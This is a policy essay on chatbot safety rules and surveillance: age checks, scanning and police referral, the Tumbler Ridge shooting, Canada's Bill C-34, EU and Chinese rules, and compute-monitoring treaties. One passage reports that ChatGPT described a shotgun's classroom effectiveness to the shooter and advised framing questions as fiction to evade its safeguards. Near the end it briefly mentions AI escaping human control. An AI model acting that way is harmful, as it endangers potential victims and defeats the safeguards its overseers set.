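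A New Jersey bill, A5607, relies on liability. The privacy group EPIC supports it, arguing that strong liability rules are necessary because chatbot companies won't voluntarily put users' safety before profits. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* is more doubtful about the bill's effect on privacy. A liability law can lead to age checks even if it never mentions them. A company that could owe damages for harming a 14-year-old has a reason to check users' ages, and a record of each check would help it in court. Legislators could reduce that pressure by stating that a company may meet its duty without checking ages if it makes the chatbot safer for everyone.

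California chose a less intrusive method in 2025. From January 2027, operating system makers must ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age bracket to apps. The law doesn't require an identity document. Children can lie about their age, but parents often set up their children's phones.

American courts may accept stricter checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. The ruling doesn't settle whether a law can require age checks for chatbots, since most of what a chatbot produces is lawful for children to read.

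Some companies estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking for documents. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active, and asks for proof only if someone disputes the result. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that social media platforms will do something similar under a Canadian bill that would bar under-16s from holding accounts. Most adults would pass without showing documents, but the platform would have to profile every user from their search and posting history.

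### How a conversation reaches the police

Chatbot companies also examine what people type. OpenAI described its process in August 2025, and other large companies use similar methods:

1. Software scans conversations for signs of forbidden use, such as planning violence.
2. If it finds any, it may send the conversation to trained staff.
3. The staff decide whether the user broke the rules, and can ban the account.
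4. If they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police.

OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer people who threatened only to harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

American law requires very little of this. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, but doesn't have to search for it. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the law allows but does not require a provider to give the government a user's messages without a warrant.

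This scanning is surveillance, even when a company does it by choice, and it leaves records. Anthropic's published rules have let it keep conversations that break its policies for up to two years and the software's safety scores for up to seven. Investigators or litigants could later demand those records for purposes unrelated to safety.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 other people were injured.

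OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she reportedly described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a memo from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. SeekYourSounds reported that the threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. The province says that OpenAI's staff met its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account.

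In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June. The company had since loosened its criteria, O'Leary wrote, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could treat a threat as imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company found only after the police named her.

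Two days before the letter, ministers had summoned OpenAI's executives to a meeting. The justice minister had warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change. O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the software's thresholds. OpenAI had made some of the changes before the meeting, so political pressure doesn't explain all of them. But the government obtained promises of closer monitoring without a vote in Parliament, much as American officials got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 by asking.

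In a September investigation, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If the report is true, OpenAI could also have reduced the danger by making the model refuse, which doesn't require telling anyone about a user.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported the province's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It has since lost an attempt to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep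 Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). These disputes are about one known killer, so officials can pursue them in court without requiring companies to monitor everyone else.

### The reporting duties proposed in Canada

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The law professor Michael Geist opposed a broad duty, arguing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a low threshold could expose innocent users to police investigations. The same logic would presumably apply to emails and stored documents, which technology companies also handle. Geist wanted companies to publish their criteria and how many reports they make, and governments to set common standards if those criteria proved too strict. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Logic that any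 government threshold would have to be very narrow.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), on June 10. The bill contains no explicit duty to report chatbot users to the police over threats of violence. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, including themselves, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being, which software can do without identifying the user.

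Companies would also have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications they made, and which agencies they contacted. These disclosures could not include personal information. This is close to what Geist had asked for in March.

Critics expect the bill to increase monitoring anyway. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, in The Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will make companies overcautious. A company unsure whether its safeguards are "adequate" may indeed watch its users more closely. But the bill doesn't penalize a company for failing to call the police, and it states that it does not require a proactive search for harmful content.

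A more serious weakness in the bill's text is that regulations could require "any measures" to address situations where a user expresses an intention to cause serious harm. Officials might use that clause to create a duty to notify the police without a new vote in Parliament. The exemption for private messages wouldn't prevent this, because it covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complained that the bill leaves dozens of important issues to regulations. An amendment could resolve this one by barring regulations that require a company to disclose a user's identity or conversations. The committee expects to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca.

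### How many innocent people a detector flags

A duty to report threats would depend on software that is rarely wrong about any one person but examines a very large number of people. The following example uses invented figures:

- 100 million people use a chatbot, and the software judges each of them once a month.
- 100 of them are planning a serious attack.
- The software flags 90 of those 100.
- It also flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

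The number of innocent people it flags each month is:

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack. The rest might include crime novelists, people playing violent games, and people describing what an abusive partner said to them.

Human reviewers would remove most of the mistakes. If they spent ten minutes on each case, the reviews would take almost 17,000 hours a month, or the work of about 100 full-time staff. If they referred 80 percent of the real planners and 1 percent of the innocent people to the police, the police would get 72 useful reports and 1,000 mistaken ones, each containing an innocent person's private conversations.

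Fourteen mistakes for each real attacker might be acceptable if the police only made a discreet phone call and then deleted the report, but much less so if they sent armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI cites the distress of an unexpected police visit as one reason to avoid too many referrals.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only ten users were planning attacks, the same process would produce about 140 mistakes for each real case. A lower threshold would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, whose messages showed no clear plan, but also far more people who only write or fantasize about violence.

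### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Union has debated similar scanning of private messages for years. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to search for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. Software can find known images with few errors by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list. Searches for new images or grooming produce more errors because the software has to estimate whether the content is abusive.

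The proposal also covered services with end-to-end encryption. To comply, providers would have to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Critics called the plan "chat control". In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt encrypted services and to limit orders to people or groups with a suspected link to abuse. In November 2025 the member states removed compulsory scanning from their own version. Under the EU's temporary rules, companies may scan messages but don't have to.

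Germany's figures suggest both the benefits and the drawbacks. In 2024 its federal police received 205,728 reports of suspected abuse material from the American clearing house. They judged about 52 percent of the reports, more than 100,000, relevant under criminal law. They found nothing criminal in the other 48 percent, which means that in nearly 100,000 cases they received someone's private material for no good reason.

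A chatbot company can scan messages without breaking encryption, because it has to process each one to answer it. The European debate is still relevant to chatbots, because legislators took three and a half years to move from compulsory scanning of everyone to a voluntary system, under pressure from a public that could read the proposed law. There was no comparable debate over the changes O'Leary promised Canada.

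### China's rules

In China, political control is part of the official meaning of AI safety. The 2023 measures on public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid content that many democracies restrict, such as incitement to terrorism. Providers that find someone using their service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

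A draft of the measures would have explicitly required users to give their real identities. The final version left that clause out, but related rules on synthetic content, which cover generated text, already require providers to verify users through a phone number, identity card or similar means. The measures include some privacy protections, such as a ban on providers collecting unnecessary personal information, but these do little to protect a dissident if the provider must report what the dissident types.

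China is also building an identity system for AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides the information. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither agency can name an agent's owner without the other, and businesses that deal with the agent learn neither piece of information.

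The design protects people from companies better than a file of passport photos would. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that run the system, admit that it protects people less from the state, because a government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They contrast it with the EU's digital identity wallet, in which users hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal.

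Critics often cite China as a warning about where Western safety rules lead. The Chinese measures show what a government can do when it combines political offences, identifiable users and a duty to report in one text, but they aren't evidence that a rule against helping with biological weapons will turn into such a system. A reader can check a Western bill for the same three features. C-34 has no duty to report threats and leaves chatbot users anonymous, but its definition of harmful content includes content that "foments hatred", which Conservative MPs consider too broad.

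### Do people change their behaviour when watched?

Surveillance can lead people to avoid lawful subjects even if nobody misuses the data. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested for this effect by comparing monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA became public. The articles covered subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", and he chose them using a list of keywords that the US government said it monitored on social media.

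Traffic to those articles had been rising, but it fell by about 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and then continued to decline. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures.

Penney had totals for each article, not records of individual readers, so he couldn't tell who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing was only two months before the disclosures, so readership may have fallen as interest in the bombing faded. His comparison groups make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The study also measured the effect of a sudden worldwide scandal, which may be much larger than the effect of a line in a chatbot's privacy policy.

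An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) is closer to the case of chatbots. People answered personal questions from a virtual interviewer on a screen. Some believed that software controlled it, and others believed that a human did. Those who believed it was software were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed more sadness. If the same is true of chatbots, telling users that staff may read their conversations could discourage some of the people it is most important for a safety system to reach. The experiment didn't test that directly, and some users may feel safer knowing that a human could step in.

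### Weighing the benefits against the costs

The potential benefits are large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week. But many useful measures don't require knowing who the user is.

| Measure | Who requires it | Can it work without identifying the user? |
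|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help plan violence | Companies' own rules; C-34 would require safeguards | Yes |
| Interrupting a crisis conversation | C-34 would | Yes |
| Checking age | Companies' own rules; the GUARD Act would | Yes, with a digital token |
| Checking identity for powerful hacking tools | Companies' own rules | No |
| Telling the police about a threat | Companies' own rules in the US and Canada; the law in China if the activity is illegal | No |

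Refusals and crisis interruptions should come first, since they can help every user with little loss of privacy. A model may mistakenly refuse a novelist or interrupt someone who only wanted to talk, but these errors don't create a police record of the user.

The benefits of police referral are harder to establish. Large chatbot companies haven't shown how many attacks their referrals prevented. Even in Tumbler Ridge, a call to the police might not have prevented the attack. They had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. A report in June 2025 could still have given them a reason to look again, and the intrusion on her privacy would have been small compared with the loss of eight lives. That justifies referring someone when a trained reviewer sees a serious threat, but not a duty to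 report everyone who writes about shooting people.

A legislature that wants more referrals should set the threshold itself, after a public debate, and require a second reviewer to agree before a company gives the police a name. The police should have to delete mistaken reports and, once it is safe, tell the people named in them. The police should also publish how many reports were useful, because companies seldom learn what happens after a referral.

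## Whether preventing catastrophe requires mass surveillance

A chatbot company can watch only the people who use its servers. It learns nothing about someone who trains a model on their own machines. Some critics conclude that a government determined to stop every dangerous AI project would have to watch everyone's machines. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone with enough computing power could build an AI that causes a catastrophe.
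2. The computing power needed keeps falling, and ordinary computers will eventually have enough.
3. A single project could cause the catastrophe, so a government has to prevent them all.
4. To prevent them all, it has to monitor all computing.
5. Anyone who takes the danger seriously must therefore accept a police state.

Haldar makes most of this case in *AI doomers will doom us*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, backed by airstrikes on illegal data centres if nothing else works. Haldar argues that a world body enforcing the halt would have to inspect every data centre and require chips that report suspicious training. Because people could also train models on ordinary processors, it would have to police those too, and ban encryption. It would also need to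 watch chip factories, search for hidden ones and check who was using a lot of electricity. Haldar expects that it would eventually look for other technologies to stop.

Peter Thiel has a similar fear. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he says that "Global Compute Governance" sounds "even worse" than the runaway AI development it would restrain. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel regards AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting infantry, building institutions that a later tyrant could use. Neither version of the argument requires AI safety to be a pretext, since sincere people could create a police state this way.

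Haldar gives two examples of humanity handling such dangers without one. The first is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing. It was less of a success for self-regulation than Haldar suggests, because a year later the US government made similar limits a condition of research funding. The second example, nuclear weapons, counts against the fourth step. International inspectors can keep track of uranium and plutonium in most countries without watching the general public, because bomb material is hard to make and few places handle it. Governments could control AI in the same way as long as its main ingredient stays as scarce.

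### What Bostrom claims

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen without that scarcity, if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly ban materials this common, and punishment wouldn't deter everyone, because some people would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom thinks this "apocalyptic residual" plausibly includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

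Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

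Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing would work against a weapon as easy to make as the one in his example. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

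Bostrom doesn't say anyone should build this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the danger is a reason for more surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. But his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a careful critique, missed this, and its writer admitted to having been "a little sloppy" after a commenter pointed it out.

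The paper also gives less support to surveillance against AI than people might expect. Its main AI example is a race to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom groups this with arms races between a few powerful states or companies, where he finds it "less clear how domestic surveillance could help". Such races call for agreements between the competitors. His argument for watching everyone applies to AI only if building a dangerous model becomes almost as easy as wiring up the glass and battery in his thought experiment.

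### The danger of lasting tyranny

Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk of abuse, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in haste, which gives that argument some support. But the expansion of Eurodac shows how a legislature can later remove limits it set.

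Many objections concern what would happen if a mass surveillance system were switched on. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because it would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely, though its author expresses little confidence in the analysis. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and told UnHerd that existential risks include a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow". *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of such risks, uses the term "response risk" for the chance that a remedy does more harm than good.

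Someone who takes catastrophe seriously therefore has to count tyranny as one too. Suppose, with invented figures, that universal surveillance would cut the risk of devastation this century from 10 percent to 4 percent but add a 5 percent risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is barely worth having, and if the added risk of tyranny were 7 percent, it would be a mistake. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so the fifth step of the police-state argument doesn't follow automatically from the other four.

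Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian states help create people who want to destroy civilization. His main illustration is from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Even if the effect is real, it may be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would lower the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or thousands. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk only modestly.

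Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous ones, instead of treating invention as random. That would be difficult for AI, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

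### How scarce the computing power is

For now, computing power on the scale needed for frontier AI is scarce. Belfield (2024) found in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear-related product has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield therefore thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Barnett (2026) wrote in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres still held the vast majority of AI chips in August, measured by performance.

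Haldar is right that people can train models on ordinary processors, but they would need an enormous number of them to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's and New York's laws. One desktop processor performing 10^12 operations a second would take about three million years.

Chips that officials can't find are a bigger problem, even if they make up a small share of the total. If one organization had gathered the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the organization could have reached 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Barnett also warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

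Chip scarcity gives much less protection once a dangerous model exists. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If someone published or stole the files of a catastrophically dangerous model, watching large data centres would no longer stop people from using it. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold each year.

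### How long a threshold stays useful

Researchers agree that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling, but their estimates of how fast differ greatly. A widely cited study of models up to 2023 found that it fell by a factor of three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly factor of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, with a range from no fall to a factor of fifty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between two and fifty.

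The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. MIRI campaigns for a halt, and a high figure suits its message that time is short, although it also makes a halt harder to enforce. The thin data are a better reason to doubt the estimate than MIRI's position is. Epoch AI points out that this method relies on a handful of models and has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year.

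A small secret project might not benefit from the full fall in required computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, needed 6 times less computation than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Developers also save computation through distillation, but someone has to build the model being distilled first.

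An example with invented figures shows what these rates mean for a law. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train today, and officials monitor every training run above 10^26. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. If the requirement halves every eight months, the time until such a model slips under the threshold is:

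8 months × log₂(10^27 ÷ 10^26) ≈ 8 × 3.3 ≈ 27 months

Officials can then lower the threshold, provided they can still find the computers involved. Suppose they can find any cluster of more than 16 chips. In a year, 16 good chips perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, a five-thousandth of what the model would take today. The number of operations the model needs would have to halve about twelve times to fall that far.

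| The requirement halves every | Fall per year | The model slips under 10^26 after | 16 chips can train it in a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months | 8 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 months | About 60 times | 7 months | 2 years |

The second step of the police-state argument is therefore plausible, and it could matter within a few years if the faster estimates are right. But the table also shows a period when only large companies can build such a model, before small groups can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest companies will probably reach any dangerous ability well before a hobbyist does. During that period, officials can prevent most of the danger by watching a few companies.

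### Treaties that monitor only large clusters

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty around this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most advanced AI development, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 top chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

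The chip limit works well for the ban, since 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in less than three weeks, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could easily ignore the approval rule.

Under these terms, inspectors would visit data centres, some universities and many technology companies, while someone with a laptop would notice no change. This is much less intrusive than the police state Haldar predicts. But Scher and colleagues accept much of Haldar's reasoning. They expect that if training requirements keep falling, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

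Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes training more efficient, which would involve much more surveillance of people than the chip rules. Officials would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so most of the public would be unaffected. But those researchers would regularly have to explain their ideas to officials without being suspected of wrongdoing, and some couldn't publish their findings. Inspectors could also miss a lot of this work, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

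Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse these powers, but argue that unrestrained development is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong only for someone who thinks that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it. They also cite as a precedent the US government's existing surveillance, which is extensive and includes Americans. The FBI's searches for protesters and political donors make that precedent more worrying than reassuring.

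Even with the treaty, a country might refuse to join or hide chips at a military site, and a developer might split a training run among many small clusters that are each legal. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assigning intelligence agencies to the search. Each measure would bring the treaty closer to what Haldar describes, through the "enforcement need" mechanism that Volokh identified.

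Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while they can still rely on less intrusive measures. He recommends, for example, limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres that officials can find. More people would also do their work on machines owned by someone else, who could keep records of it.

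### Verification that hides the content

An auditor may be able to check whether a chip is in use without learning anything about the work it is doing. Belfield describes a proposal in which the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can answer in time, but one that is secretly training a model may not.

Suppose a company says that 1,000 of its chips are idle, but 100 of them are training a secret model. If an auditor tests 50 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of missing all the busy ones is about 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. But the test can't show what the chips the company reports as busy are doing, and it can't cover undeclared chips.

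When chips are in use, an inspector needs to tell whether they are training a model or running a finished one, or check that a training run stayed within its limit. Ansari found that the tools treaties need most for this, such as tamper-resistant meters and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The total is five and a half to eight years. In the example above, the meters would arrive before 16 chips were enough only if the training requirement fell at the slowest of the three rates.

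Without such tools, inspectors would have to rely on cruder methods. Barnett says countries that distrust the monitoring could give each other full access to what their chips are doing, or switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it. Full access would expose customers' data, while switching the chips off would protect customers' privacy but prevent them from using AI.

How much surveillance officials would need to find an AI project through electricity records depends on the project's size. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Officials could look for projects of that size by checking the meters of large buildings. Sixteen top AI chips, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. Officials would have to examine the records of ordinary households to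 find a cluster that small.

### Defences that tolerate some spread

The third step of the argument is too pessimistic about many dangers. It assumes that a government must stop every dangerous project because nothing can limit the damage afterwards. But software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health systems and improved air filters, which would all help against an engineered virus. Most of these defences don't require anyone to identify attackers in advance.

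Some defences do involve checks on people. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines, and that suppliers of biological materials check their customers more thoroughly. This is surveillance, but it covers people who buy dangerous materials, a much smaller group than computer owners.

Scher and colleagues consider defences insufficient. They argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the protection against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while, for example if AI learns to break into hospital computers before the hospitals update their software. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. The first two objections are good reasons not to rely on defences alone. The third is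 more speculative, but it points to the threat that defences handle worst, which is an AI that escapes human control and adapts to attempts to stop it.

Monitoring large clusters and building defences work better together than separately. In the example, monitoring gave governments between two and eight years before a small group could train the dangerous model. If governments use that time to work on vaccines and safer software, fewer of the projects they later fail to stop will be catastrophic. Otherwise, they may well have to choose, as Haldar predicts, between watching every computer and accepting the danger.

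Even then, watching every computer might not work. Bostrom acknowledges that if a weapon were destructive enough and easy enough to make, one country that refused to monitor its citizens could leave the whole world exposed. People everywhere else would have given up their privacy and still be in danger.
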